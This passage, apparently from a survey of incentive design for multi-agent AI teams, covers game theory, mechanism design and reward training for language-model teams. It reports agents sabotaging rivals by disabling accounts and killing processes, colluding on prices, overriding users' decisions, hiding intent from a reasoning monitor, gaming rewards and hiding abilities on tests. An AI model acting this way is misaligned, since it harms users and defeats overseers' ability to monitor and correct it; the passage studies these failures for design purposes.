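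Paccagnan and colleagues note the counterintuitive consequence that agents can have a better guarantee when their rewards differ from G than when each agent's reward is G itself. But the method requires the designer to specify how G adds up over separate sites. A privacy leak that occurs only when two software modules run together doesn't belong to either module, so a score for it would not fit this form.

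### When members see only part of the team

All these guarantees assume that agents can see who else is at a site. Singh, Wesley and Brown (2025), in *Optimal Utility Design with Arbitrary Information Networks*, extended the linear programme to teams in which each agent sees the choices of only some of the others, and its reward counts only those agents. For covering problems in which some agents could not see anyone else's choices, they calculated that difference rewards gave the best guarantee.

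Singh and Brown (2026) proved in *Deriving the Pure Price of Anarchy for Networked Resource Allocation Games* that, for covering problems, any communication failure limits the best possible guarantee to 1/2. Gairing's rule then loses its worst-case advantage. Difference rewards still guarantee 1/2 as long as at least one agent in every pair can see the other.

This is a limit on the guarantee, and in some cases a missing link can even help. In the three-site example, if agent 2 can't see agent 1, it expects the full value of r1 and goes there. Agent 1, which can see agent 2, then moves to r2.

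A designer often won't know which links will fail. For scores with diminishing returns, where each additional agent at a site adds no more than the one before, Singh and colleagues calculated that the rule that works best with full information stays close to optimal after some or all agents become blind. For scores with increasing returns, as when several robots are needed to lift a heavy object, Singh and Brown proved that the best rule rewards each agent as if it were alone at the site, whatever the network, so agents don't need to see one another.

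Both papers cover only problems that have an equilibrium in definite choices. Under some combinations of network and reward rule, some problems have no such equilibrium, so the guarantee does not apply to them.

### One language model per user

The theory assumes that a designer sets the rewards and that the members reliably pursue them. Language-model agents usually get their objectives from a prompt, and they may pursue them badly or consider other things. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested what happens when each agent serves a different user and the users' requests compete for something they share. The study, from Anthropic's Fellows Program, covered 77 scenarios in four environments, normally with 20 runs for each combination of scenario and arrangement.

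They compared a coordinator, here a single agent that received every user's request, with teams that had one agent per user. Some teams could exchange messages, and the silent teams could not. The group's outcome serves as G, but no agent in the basic teams was told to maximise it. The table gives results for two Anthropic models, first Claude Opus 5 and then Claude Sonnet 5.

| What the users share | What counts as success | Coordinator | Team with messages |
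|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget for 4 to 16 researchers' jobs | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% |
| A queue for merging four users' code before a release | Value of merged changes, as a share of the best possible | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% |
| A fully booked clinic's calendar | The urgent patient gets a timely appointment and the displaced patient a new one | 84.3%, 74.2% | 70.5%, 65.3% |
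| A group food order or booking | The final order honours one user's special request | About twice the team's rate | About half the coordinator's rate |

The silent teams did worst with the computing budget, reaching 7% and 2% of the best possible value. But in the clinic, they matched or beat the teams that could send messages for four of the five models tested. The clinic's agents could read shared patient notes and the calendar, so they could coordinate without writing to one another.

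Unlike any member of a team, the coordinator has every user's goal and every user's information. The clinic results give some idea of how much each matters. In half the scenarios, a patient's facts arrived in pieces over several calls, often to different agents. In those scenarios, a team of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol agents succeeded in 56.9% of cases, against 92.6% for the coordinator. When each patient gave all the facts in one call, the gap almost disappeared, at 92.8% against 96.8%. For Opus 5, the gap was about as large with single calls (71.1% against 83.3%) as with scattered facts. Of the patients with scattered facts that Opus 5's team missed, 80% had given every relevant fact to some agent by the end. Missing information therefore explains much of the gap for GPT-5.6-sol and much less of it for Opus 5.

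### Which fixes helped

With the computing budget, no one on the teams set priorities across users. Paliskara and colleagues added a team lead, an agent with no jobs of its own, and told it to maximise the total value of finished work. Teams with any version of the lead did better than the leaderless team at every size. When they also told the lead to rank jobs by value, the team outperformed the coordinator with four and eight users, but not with sixteen.

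The merge queue had the same weakness. Teams merged the more valuable change first in only 19% to 49% of pairs, compared with at least 97% for the coordinator. Adding a lead that announced which change to drop, and a priority order visible to everyone, raised both models' teams to 97% of the best value. Without the lead, Opus 5's agents did about as well when they knew the order, and so did Sonnet 5's agents when they were also told to drop the last change.

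In the clinic, agents often offered an urgent patient something other than an appointment that day. Opus 5's agents tended to book a later date to avoid moving a routine appointment, while Sonnet 5's often suggested a waiting list, self-care or the emergency department. Three added instructions told the agents not to accept any substitute for a same-day visit, to act on information that came through another caller, and to book before ending the call. These instructions raised success to 95.3% for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5. Both rates are higher than the coordinators', although the coordinators in that comparison didn't have the new instructions.

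Having a lead agent made no difference to the group orders. The special request had reached the agent that placed the order in 94% to 99% of completed runs. But the message was in that agent's context at checkout in only 47% to 67% of them, because the agent often checked out before new messages appeared there. Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed cases and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. The order included the request in 73.1% of Opus 5's reruns, compared with 45.5% when they changed nothing and 47.4% when they allowed only the lead to check out.

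A lead that holds the full goal can supply missing priorities, but it can't make up for a message nobody has read. A designer has to find out which problem the team has before choosing a fix. The leads and instructions also came from experimenters who controlled the whole environment. When users who don't know each other send agents to the same booking system, there may be nobody who can appoint a lead.

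### Where the agents differ from rational players

In the larger teams sharing a computing budget, most agents did nothing. With Sonnet 5, 66% of the agents in teams of four acted at some point, but only 10% did in teams of sixteen. With GPT-5.6-sol, the share dropped from 82% to 25%. Game theory assumes that players take any available gain, so one would expect every agent to grab budget for its own user. The larger teams settled, but probably not at an equilibrium, because an agent that never submits a job gets nothing for its user and could hardly have done worse by submitting one.

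Some agents passed up gains that would have come at another user's expense. Opus 5 never stopped or shrank other users' jobs without their consent, and Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per run, compared with 3.9 to 7.1 times for agents running OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen model. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so this restraint may have reduced the value the group achieved. Paliskara and colleagues also used Sonnet 5 to classify whether users had consented, and didn't check its classifications against people's.

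Equilibrium also requires each player to respond to what the others are actually doing. *CooperBench*, a test of coding agents on real open-source projects, found that agents often had wrong expectations about their partners' plans and broke their own commitments. Their success rate was on average 30% lower when they worked together than when they worked alone. An agent that is wrong about its partner's plans can do its best for its own goal and still make a choice it would change if it knew what its partner was doing.

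Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents found options that no designer would have listed. Three copies of the same model were each told to move the same program to a different programming language, without knowing about the others. They had four hours and enough access to interfere with one another. They soon began to sabotage each other's work. Some disabled the others' accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly killed competing processes, or disguised their code as another agent's.

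Only one language could win, so no outcome could satisfy all three instructions. Each model was run 120 times, and the results differed greatly between models. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, though in some of these one agent locked the others out before reversing this. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In many of the truces, the agents removed their malicious code and asked for a human to step in. An agent that cared only about its assigned goal would have had little reason to do this, but the people responsible would probably want it.

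In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents held a performance contest between the languages instead. The agent assigned to Rust, a fast language, proposed measures that looked neutral but it expected to favour Rust. It won, and the losing agents stopped following their users' instructions. This ended the conflict, but the agents had decided a question that was their users' to decide.

Anthropic also had three to eight agents sell goods with identical wholesale costs, each aiming to maximise its own profit. The agents colluded. When they had a private channel, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. They also matched one another's prices to the penny without any direct channel, by watching a public board of listings. In the textbook version of this game, by contrast, customers buy from the cheapest seller. If the sellers meet only once, rivals undercut any price well above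 cost, so prices fall to about cost.

This behaviour can be consistent with the theory. When the same sellers meet repeatedly, one that undercuts the others may face a price war later, so keeping prices high can itself be an equilibrium. A designer who has agents bid against one another for tasks to get low bids could likewise end up with high ones, even if every agent pursues exactly the reward it was given.

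## What incentives can do when information is hidden and work is hard to measure

The reward rules described so far need a designer who can see what each member did and score it. But members often know things the designer doesn't, or work in ways nobody observes. Mechanism design is a branch of economics for designing rules under which self-interested members still produce the outcome the designer wants. The rules specify what members report, how the reports lead to a decision, and what each member receives.

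### Paying members to report truthfully

Suppose a coordinator has to decide whether to freeze a shared code base for a day so that agent A can restructure it. A's part of the work would gain 5 from the freeze, B's would lose 4 and C's would lose 3. The total is −2, so the coordinator should refuse. But only the agents know these numbers. If A cares only about its own part, it can claim a gain of 10. The reported total is then 3, so the coordinator agrees, and A gains 5 while the team loses 2.

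Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, studied this problem in a firm whose head relies on reports from the managers of its subunits. The solution, now called a Groves payment, gives each member the benefit that all the others report from the chosen option. Here A would receive −7 if the freeze goes ahead and nothing if it doesn't. By exaggerating, A would end up with 5 − 7 = −2, so it does better to tell the truth and get 0. If A's true gain were 8, the honest total would be 1, the freeze would go ahead, and A would get 8 − 7 = 1. Understating the gain would cost A that 1. In general,

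A's total = A's true benefit + the others' reported benefits

The coordinator maximises this same sum when A reports its true benefit, so it then chooses the option that is best for A, whatever the others report. The designer can also subtract any amount that does not depend on A's report, just as a difference reward subtracts a term that does not depend on the member's own move.

Groves compares this payment with two familiar ones. A wage that depends on doing the right thing requires the head to know what the right thing was. A share of the profits, like a team reward, requires the head to know only the total profit, but it rewards good and bad performers alike. The Groves payment requires no information beyond the reports.

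The scheme protects against a single liar, but not against agents who agree to lie together. If B and C both claim to gain 10 from the freeze, the freeze goes ahead, and B's total is −4 + 5 + 10 = 11 while C's is −3 + 5 + 10 = 12. In Groves's model, the managers communicate only with the head, so such an agreement is hard to arrange. Agents that share a message board could arrange it easily.

*Mechanism-Based Intelligence* (Grassi, 2026) adapts the payment to AI agents whose actions are numbers. A planner calculates how much a small change in each agent's action would change the system's loss, and sends the agent this figure as a price. The agent weighs the price against its own costs, which it can keep private. Under these prices, an agent that does the best for itself also minimises the overall loss, given what the others do. The guarantees require a loss function that is known to the planner,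 changes smoothly with every action, and has a single lowest point. The method is therefore a poor fit for all-or-nothing outcomes, such as whether software leaks patient records. The paper also leaves open whether the planner's objective reflects what people value.

### When only the team's total is visible

Hidden effort causes problems even when no member has private information to report. Suppose two members share a task, and a member that works puts in effort it values at 1 and adds 1.5 to the team's output. Both should work, since together they would produce 3 with effort valued at 2. But the designer sees only the total. If the two split it equally, a member gets back 0.75 of the 1.5 it adds, which is too little to make up for its effort, so neither works.

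Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, showed that no other way of dividing the output solves this. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, fills in the proof and explains why. When output falls, the designer can't tell who stopped working, so everyone's pay has to fall by enough to deter everyone. In the example, each member must lose at least 1, for a total of at least 2. But output falls by only 1.5 when one member stops, and a rule that always hands out exactly what the team produced can't cut total pay by more than that.

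The designer can restore effort by letting pay and output come apart. The table shows two ways to do it.

| Pay rule | Each member's net gain if both work | A member's net gain if it alone stops | Paid out when the team produces 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 0.5 | 0.75 | 3 |
| The whole output to each member | 2 | 1.5 | 6 |
| 1.2 each if output reaches 3, otherwise nothing | 0.2 | 0 | 2.4 |

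Under the second rule, a member that works gets the full 1.5 it adds, so it gains from working whatever the other member does, but the designer pays out twice what the team produced. The third rule, of a kind that Border describes, never pays out more than the team produces. It needs somebody outside the team to keep the remainder, including the whole output when the team misses its target. Holmstrom argues that this gives an owner a role that the workers in a partnership can't fill. Unlike the second rule, the third also has a bad equilibrium in which both members idle, because a member that works alone gets nothing for its effort.

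Rasmusen (1987) showed in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* that the remedy does not generally work for members who dislike risk, although a contract that punishes all but one of them after a bad result can sometimes get full effort without breaking the budget.

### Rewards that cost nothing

Holmstrom's limit arises because members must be paid out of what they produce. Training rewards are numbers, so giving every member a large one uses nothing up. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) therefore treats rewards for AI agents as free and unbounded. Groves had already suggested thinking of pay as a "success indicator", in which case the payments need not add up to any particular amount.

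A team reward is the second rule in the table, since every member receives the whole of G. The budget limit therefore doesn't constrain training. In theory the rewards can be unbounded, but group-relative training divides by their spread, so multiplying them all by ten has no effect. A designer can make one part of the reward outweigh another, but can't strengthen a model's incentives by scaling up the whole reward.

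The limit applies again when agents pay one another in something scarce, such as money or computing time. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) lists budget balance (payments between members add up to zero) as a common requirement for agents with partly conflicting interests. This makes sense when the agents act for separate owners, none of whom wants to subsidise the rest.

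### What happens to work that nobody measures

Free rewards don't help with work that the designer can't measure. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute over paying teachers for their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drop whatever the tests didn't measure, such as curiosity and creative thinking. A footnote mentions a South Carolina teacher caught in 1989 giving pupils the answers to a statewide test.

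In their model, a worker divides attention among several tasks and is reluctant to do more work, whichever task it is for. Paying more for one task then draws attention away from the others. The harder it is to measure the other tasks, the weaker the incentive for the measurable one should be, and sometimes a fixed wage is best even when part of the work can be measured well. The model assumes that people on a fixed wage still do some work willingly.

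Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this to AI. Their agent has a fixed amount of effort, such as computation, to spread over several qualities of its output. Let w be the value of a quality to the designer and r the reward for it. The agent behaves as if each quality had the weight

- λr + (1 − λ)w if the evaluation covers it
- (1 − λ)w if the evaluation misses it

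Here λ is the extent to which the reward, rather than the designer's real aims, drives the agent's behaviour. The paper proves that whenever λ is above zero, the agent puts too little effort into anything the evaluation misses.

Suppose the hospital values working bookings and privacy equally, the tests cover only bookings, and the quality of each grows with the square root of the effort spent on it. The best split of effort is then half and half. With w = 1, r = 1 and λ = 0.5, the agent's weights are 1 on bookings and 0.5 on privacy, so it spends 80% of its effort on bookings. If the designer triples the reward for bookings, that share rises to 94%.

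Whether rewarding one kind of work harms another depends on whether the two compete for effort. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) describes the distinction economists draw between substitutes, where effort on one task makes effort on another harder, and complements, where it makes the other easier. Clear code is easier to get through the tests and easier for the hospital's staff to repair, so a reward for passing tests might also make the code easier to repair. Privacy checks that slow the coder down are more likely to be neglected.

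Wang and Huang also argue that evaluation falls further behind as an agent gets more tools, because every pair of tools can interact. If all pairs do, ten tools give at least 55 qualities to check and a hundred give at least 5,050. With five checks per tool, a designer covers 50 of the 55 but only 500 of the 5,050. The argument probably extends to pairs of team members. But it counts every interaction equally and assumes that each needs its own check. Some interactions hardly matter, and one test of the assembled system can exercise many of them together.

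A larger reward can't close the gap because, as Bergemann and colleagues put it, a reward can respond only to what the evaluator can identify. They compare such a reward to an incomplete contract, which leaves out some of what matters to the parties. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) credits this view of AI rewards to a 2019 paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield.

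### Options for safety work without a score

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest weakening the reward for the measurable task and restricting what the worker can do, since rules can replace incentives where performance is hard to measure. A designer of AI teams could try both. For the hospital, a rule could deny the coder access to real patient records, however useful they would be for testing.

The third response is to divide the work differently. Their model puts the easiest tasks to measure in one job and the rest in another, and gives strong incentives only for the first job. On this reasoning, a team with partial objectives could protect privacy better than a single agent. A coder could be trained hard to pass tests while a separate reviewer, with no stake in the tests, looked after privacy.

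Applying this to trained models raises two difficulties. First, a worker on a fixed wage still works, but a model learns nothing from a fixed reward, because no attempt scores above the group's average. The reviewer's care for privacy would have to come from earlier training or from its instructions. Second, if the coder and the reviewer share one set of weights, as in some of Zhao and colleagues' runs, training the coder also changes the reviewer, so only their prompts would separate the two jobs.

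### Teams as principals and agents

Economists call whoever delegates a task the principal and whoever carries it out the agent. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) proposes treating a coordinator as the principal and its sub-agents as the agents. Like an employer, the coordinator sees only part of the work. Showing it everything would use up the context that delegation was meant to save, and it still couldn't read the computation inside a sub-agent's weights.

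They borrow two terms for the risks. Moral hazard arises when an agent takes actions the principal can't see, such as skipping a check it reports having done. Adverse selection arises when an agent hides what kind of agent it is before it gets the job, for example by appearing cooperative to gain trust. Their agenda for addressing both is to limit the possible outcomes and redesign the incentives, but it doesn't include a tested mechanism.

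Their argument also requires sub-agents whose goals conflict with the principal's. As evidence, they cite experiments in which models deceived people or acted against them, some in simulations where the model faced replacement. But a team can fail without this conflict. A coder that never sees the assembled program fail has nothing more to report, so better incentives for honesty would not help it.

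### Mechanisms for agents with unknown preferences and abilities

Bergemann and colleagues drop the usual assumption that the designer knows what the agents can do. An agent's type consists of its preferences, its possible actions, and what it believes and can find out about the world. The designer commits to rewards that depend on what the agent reports and then does. A report can be a statement or a score on a test before deployment. An agent can hide an ability by failing the test on purpose, but it can't fake one it lacks.

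Their central result is a revelation principle. A designer who can get any given outcome from a complicated set of rules can also get it from rules under which each agent reports its type honestly and then follows a recommended plan. This narrows the search for good rules, but the rules have to deter agents from lying, disobeying, and doing both together. For instance, an agent might pretend to be weak and then use an ability it has hidden.

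The paper also gives a test for whether rewards can make a single agent follow a given plan. Roughly, the test considers every closed loop of situations and supposes that in each situation the agent takes the action meant for the next one. If doing this around some loop would leave the agent better off in total, no reward schedule can make it follow the plan, because the rewards cancel out around the loop. A similar test covers swaps between reports. Even when suitable rewards exist, the result guarantees only that the desired behaviour is one equilibrium, and there may be others. The paper leaves preventing collusion to future work.

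One of the paper's examples uses two agents to correct each other. Each chooses a number, and the designer wants both numbers to match a true value that only the agents can see. Suppose the value is 10, but agent 1 prefers to be 3 too low and agent 2 prefers to be 3 too high. Without a penalty, they choose 7 and 13. The designer doesn't know the size of these biases, only that they are equal and opposite. In this simple case, the paper's formula becomes a penalty on the gap between the two numbers. Each agent already loses the square of its distance from its preferred number. If each also loses 4.5 times the square of the gap, they choose 9.7 and 10.3. Increasing the penalty can bring both numbers as close to 10 as the designer wants.

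The method also works when the biases aren't exact opposites, as long as they lie on a known curve where one falls as the other rises and both are zero at the same point. The gap between the answers then reveals both biases, and the rewards cancel them. Without such a curve, the method can fail completely. If both agents prefer to be 3 too high, for example, both choose 13 instead of 10, so the gap is zero and the penalty has no effect. Bergemann and colleagues say finding the best rewards for unrelated biases remains an open problem.

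That is a serious restriction for today's teams, whose members often run on the same model and so may well share its biases. A designer could try to create opposed biases, for example by rewarding two members for arguing opposite sides, but would still need to know how the biases relate.

### Whether trained models pursue their rewards

All these results assume that agents respond to the rewards the rules set. Training on a reward may not produce such an agent, and a deployed model usually receives no reward. A coder trained to pass tests may aim to pass tests or to please whoever reads its code, or it may have picked up habits that happened to pass. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge the problem and cite work on goal misgeneralisation, in which a system coherently pursues a goal that its designers did not intend. If that has happened, a proof that honesty maximises a member's reward is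 little evidence that the member will be honest.

Rauba and colleagues reply that economic models simplify people too, and that language-model agents fit the assumption better because developers explicitly train them to optimise objectives. But the dispute is about what this training produces in the model, since both sides already accept that developers train agents this way.

A better reply is that the theory only has to predict behaviour. Wang and Huang require that an agent act as if it maximised their weighted sum, whatever goes on inside it. They propose testing this with a standard economic check for contradictions in how an agent spends its tokens as budgets and prices change. Bergemann and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which GPT models often passed such consistency tests, and a 2025 study in which larger models made more consistent choices. They also expect market competition to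 push future systems towards coherent preferences. But they note that a model's measured preferences can change with its prompt, and an agent can consistently pursue the wrong goal.

Their own theory allows for wrong goals, since it treats the agent's preferences as unknown. But it assumes that the agent adds the designer's reward to whatever else it values and acts on the sum. The theory doesn't cover an agent that gives the promised reward no weight, unless the designer can physically block the actions that agent would otherwise take.

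The most convincing reply is that training selects among models. If developers retrain or remove models when they detect misconduct, the models that remain will tend to be those whose misconduct escapes detection, even if none of them understands the arrangement. Bergemann and colleagues point to an experiment in which a model trained against a monitor of its written reasoning learned to hide its intent while it kept exploiting the task. An incentive result can therefore be read as a prediction of which behaviour training will strengthen. On that reading, Holmstrom and Milgrom's result gives good reason to expect that training on tests that don't measure care for privacy will weaken it when protecting privacy competes with scoring well.

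This reply applies to behaviour that training has had a chance to shape. It is much weaker for a team that a designer assembles by prompting, where a Groves payment is only a sentence in the instructions. The agents that Paliskara and colleagues tested often passed up gains for their own users, so a designer would have to check whether a promised payment changes what agents do.

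## Training language models with a different reward for each role

Reinforcement learning can build into a team member an incentive that a prompt can only describe. Researchers have begun to train language-model teams in which each role has its own score, mostly on mathematics, code and question answering, where a program can check the result. What a member learns depends on what its score leaves out and on how the training algorithm compares attempts.

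### One training step for a coder and a tester

Zhao and colleagues gave each member of their coder–tester pair the reward

reward = α · (team reward) + (local reward)

The team reward is the share of a trusted set of tests that the coder's program passes. The coder's local reward consists of 0.1 for a program that compiles, 0.1 for one that runs without crashing, and up to 0.8 for the share of trusted tests it passes. The tester's local reward depends mainly on whether a known-correct program passes the tester's tests. The weight α was 1 in all the experiments and was not tuned.

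A training step goes like this:

1. The coder writes four programs for the same problem. The tester writes four tests, each with an input and the output it expects.
2. A scoring program calculates the reward for every attempt. The algorithm compares each program with the average of the four programs, and each test with the average of the four tests.
3. The team carries forward the highest-scoring program and the highest-scoring test. If the program produces the expected output, the run ends. Otherwise, both members read a record of the mismatch and make four new attempts, for up to four rounds.
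4. After collecting runs on a batch of problems, the algorithm changes the weights. If the members have separate weights, the coder's model learns only from programs and the tester's only from tests. If they share weights, one update uses both.

In the earlier example, four programs pass 20%, 50%, 50% and 80% of the tests. If all of them run and α is 1, their rewards are 0.56, 1.10, 1.10 and 1.64. The coder's team and local rewards measure nearly the same thing here, so the total rises linearly with the share of tests passed. Because group-relative training removes the rewards' average and scale, any other positive α would give these four programs exactly the same training signal.

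With 8-billion-parameter models and separate weights, the trained team solved 33.1% of the problems in LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, up from 28.0% before training. A coder trained alone solved 25.7%. With shared weights, the trained team solved 30.3%. Sharing worked better in some mathematics experiments, where the two roles need similar reasoning. On OlympiadBench, a team of 1.7-billion-parameter models scored 39.6% with shared weights and 35.2% with separate ones.

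Training a team's members together can work much better than training them separately. In a route-planning task, one member wrote path-finding code and the other checked the output and chose the moves. The team succeeded 16% of the time when Zhao and colleagues trained the two separately, and 96% when they trained them together. Swapping the jointly trained models' roles cut success to 6%, about the same as one untrained agent, because each had become too specialised to do the other's job.

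One example of what the members learn comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. One member works out a route for the box, and a planner moves the player. Before training, the planner sent the player along the box's route and into a wall. After training, it first moved the player behind the box and then pushed. Training raised the 8-billion-parameter team's success rate at Sokoban from 16% to 98%.

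### Easy tests can satisfy the tester's reward

The tester could earn full marks for correctness by writing tests that don't help the coder. For the hospital's booking system, it might check that an empty calendar contains no colliding appointments. The known-correct program passes this test, but almost any faulty program would pass it too.

The team reward does little to discourage weak tests, which leave bugs in the coder's work undetected. Under the published algorithm, it can't favour one of the four tests over another. The team carries only one test forward, so there is only one team result, and all four tests receive the same team reward. Adding the same number to all four rewards doesn't change how they compare, so the value of α makes almost no difference for the tester in this task, as for the coder.

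The rule for choosing which attempt to carry forward has a related weakness, because the proof Zhao and colleagues use to justify it assumes that an attempt with a higher immediate score is at least as likely to lead to success as one with a lower score. An easy test can break this assumption by scoring higher than a demanding test that would have led the coder to a bug but whose expected output is slightly wrong.

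An appendix to the paper describes an additional reward term that would help. It uses mutation testing, which inserts small faults into a correct program and counts how many of the faulty versions the tests catch. Tests that catch 60% or more get full marks, and the empty-calendar test would get close to none. However, the tester's printed weights add up to 1.8 instead of 1, and the main text describes the tester's reward without this term, so it is unclear how much the term counted in training.

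The paper's other experiments don't resolve this question. In one, Zhao and colleagues replaced the detailed rewards with a simple score for success and valid formatting. Accuracy fell by at most four percentage points, but they tested this only on Sokoban, Sudoku and route planning, not on code. They also found that the coder and the tester agreed in fewer rounds as training went on, which they treat as evidence of closer collaboration, but easier tests would also produce quicker agreement. The trained team outperformed the coder trained alone, so its tests were probably still somewhat useful. Counting how many faulty programs the tests catch before and after training would be a more direct check.

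### Rewards that depend on another member's judgement

A designer can also make one member's reward depend on how another member responds to its work. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (Park, Cho and Lee, 2026) describes one such method, called DAC (Divide and Cooperate). A searcher collects documents, and a generator uses them to answer a question. The generator can also abstain (decline to answer) if the documents seem insufficient, and an outside check determines whether they are.

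| Documents | Generator's response | Searcher's reward | Generator's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Right answer | 1 | 1 |
| Sufficient | Wrong answer | 1 | 0 |
| Sufficient | Abstains | 0 | 0 |
| Insufficient | Abstains | 0 | 1 |
| Insufficient | Answers | 0 | 0 |

The searcher doesn't lose its reward when the generator misreads good documents, and the generator can still earn a reward after a bad search. The searcher also has to find documents that the generator will use at its current level of skill. When Park and colleagues rewarded the searcher for right answers instead, its searches improved more slowly. When they rewarded it only for finding sufficient documents, its searches improved quickly, but the generator improved little at using those documents.

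When searches often fail, the generator can easily earn rewards by abstaining, so it can learn to abstain too often. To counter this, Park and colleagues added irrelevant documents to sets that contained enough information to answer the question. The right response was still to answer, so the generator had to learn to do so despite the irrelevant documents. Across seven question-answering benchmarks, DAC averaged 47.2% with the Qwen3-8B model. The two best alternatives, a single trained agent and a trained team, both averaged 45.6%.

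The check for sufficiency was crude, accepting a set of documents if any of them contained the reference answer. A document that mentioned the right name in an unrelated context would pass, so neither member had to ensure that the documents supported the answer.

*SAGE* (Peng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) went further and used scores given by one member to train others. Four roles shared one model. A challenger wrote new problems with answer keys, a planner outlined a solution, a solver followed the outline, and a critic rated the problems and the plans. The solver's reward was 60% for a correct answer, 20% for the plan's rating and 20% for correct formatting. The planner's reward was half for the critic's rating of its plan and half for formatting, so it earned nothing directly for a plan that led to the right answer. The critic earned reward only for formatting, not for accurate ratings.

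The challenger's reward had three equal parts: the critic's rating, formatting, and how often the solver failed. The challenger could exploit the third part by writing problems with wrong answer keys, because correct solutions would then count as failures. The system dropped the third part if the critic rated a problem below 0.7 out of 1, and it checked that answer keys were readable and that code tests would run. Neither step guarantees that the key is right.

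With a 7-billion-parameter model, SAGE raised the average score on nine mathematics and coding benchmarks from 47.6% to 50.1%. But in a run with a 3-billion-parameter model, validation accuracy peaked at 69.5% between about steps 100 and 140, then fell to 61.6% by step 240. Meanwhile, the challenger kept adding problems that met the critic's standard, and the collection grew from 1,136 problems to more than 20,000. Peng and colleagues suggest that the model became too specialised in the problems it had generated.

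Zhang's survey describes two other designs. MALT divides reasoning among members that generate, verify and refine an answer, and scores each role by its own standard and on its intermediate steps. The main risk Zhang identifies for role-specific standards is that they may conflict. For instance, a verifier could earn its reward for objections that make the refiner's answer worse. M-GRPO extends the group comparison to hierarchical teams and mixes team and local scores. The risk in such mixtures is that one component dominates the others.

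### Comparing each member with its own average

Even when all members share a single team score, training can steer them wrong if the algorithm compares that score with the wrong average. In *Dr. MAS*, Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied teams whose members all received the same score for the final result, but some members acted more often than others or only in certain situations.

Suppose a team attempts a question eight times. In four runs, it answers directly and is right every time. In the other four, it calls a search agent and is right only once. The average score across all eight is 0.625. If the algorithm normalises scores against this average, the search agent's one success gets +0.77 and each of its three failures gets −1.29. These total −3.1, so the algorithm discourages the search agent's messages overall, even though the agent may only have acted when the team was already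 in difficulty. If the algorithm instead uses the search agent's own average of 0.25, the success gets +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. These total zero, and the algorithm favours good searches over bad ones.

Feng and colleagues prove that a poorly matched average can make some updates far too large. They saw this in a team with a verifier that decided whether to search, an agent that searched and an agent that answered. When each member was a 7-billion-parameter model with its own weights, ordinary group-relative training led the team to stop calling the search agent. The team's average accuracy across seven benchmarks was 28.0%, compared with 42.1% for a single trained agent. Using a separate average for each member raised the team's accuracy to 43.8%. When the members shared weights, separate averages raised accuracy only from 41.5% to 42.5%.

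SAGE also calculates the average and spread of scores separately for each role. This puts the roles' updates on a similar scale but doesn't change what the scores measure. In Feng and colleagues' team of agents, a good search still counts as a failure if the answering agent misreads the results. Methods that credit individual members or messages, such as SHARP and C3, address that problem.

The table summarises what each member's training omits.

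| Team | Member | Scored on | Not scored on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Coder | Passing the trusted tests | Anything those tests omit |
| Zhao and colleagues | Tester | Whether a correct program passes its tests | Whether the tests catch faults, unless the additional term applied |
| Park and colleagues | Searcher | Finding sufficient documents that the generator accepts | Whether the final answer is right |
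| Park and colleagues | Generator | Right answers, and abstaining when documents are insufficient | Whether the documents support the answer |
| Peng and colleagues | Challenger | The critic's rating, the solver's failures, formatting | Whether its answer keys are right |
| Peng and colleagues | Planner | The critic's rating, formatting | Whether its plans lead to right answers |
| Peng and colleagues | Solver | Mostly right answers | Whether its reasoning is sound |
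| Peng and colleagues | Critic | Formatting | Whether its ratings are accurate |
| Feng and colleagues | Every member | The team's final result | Its own contribution |

### Kimi's temporary bonuses for its coordinator

Moonshot AI trained only the coordinator of its Kimi agent teams. In the announcement of its K2.5 model, Kimi gives the coordinator's reward as

reward = (task score) + λ₁ · (parallel work) + λ₂ · (finished subtasks)

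The bonus for parallel work addresses what Kimi calls serial collapse, in which a coordinator that could start other agents does everything itself. A coordinator that never delegates gets no experience of delegating well, so training on the task score alone may never teach it to delegate. But this bonus can also encourage the coordinator to start many subagents that have nothing useful to do. The bonus for finished subtasks reduces this incentive, because subagents without real work earn it less easily.

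A coordinator might still assign subtasks that are trivial to finish. Suppose starting additional subagents earns a bonus of 0.1 but lowers the chance of a right answer by 5 percentage points. If a right answer is worth 1, the coordinator gains 0.05 on average by starting them. According to Zhang, Moonshot AI removes this incentive by gradually reducing both bonuses to zero during training, so that only the task score counts by the end. The company hasn't published how quickly it reduces them.

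The *Prompt Engineering Guide*, a website about building with language models, gives two reasons for keeping the subagents' weights frozen. A correct final answer doesn't mean every subagent did well, so rewarding all of them could reinforce bad work. Training many agents on sparse, noisy rewards is also unstable. Freezing the subagents means the coordinator learns to direct helpers whose abilities don't change.

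Freezing the subagents prevents them from adapting to the coordinator. In Zhao and colleagues' route-planning task, members that had learned together did far better than members that had learned separately, although the models were small and the task was simple. Freezing may also help safety, because training for speed and task success can't weaken a subagent's existing tendency to refuse to expose private records. However, the coordinator could still learn to write instructions that get around that tendency.

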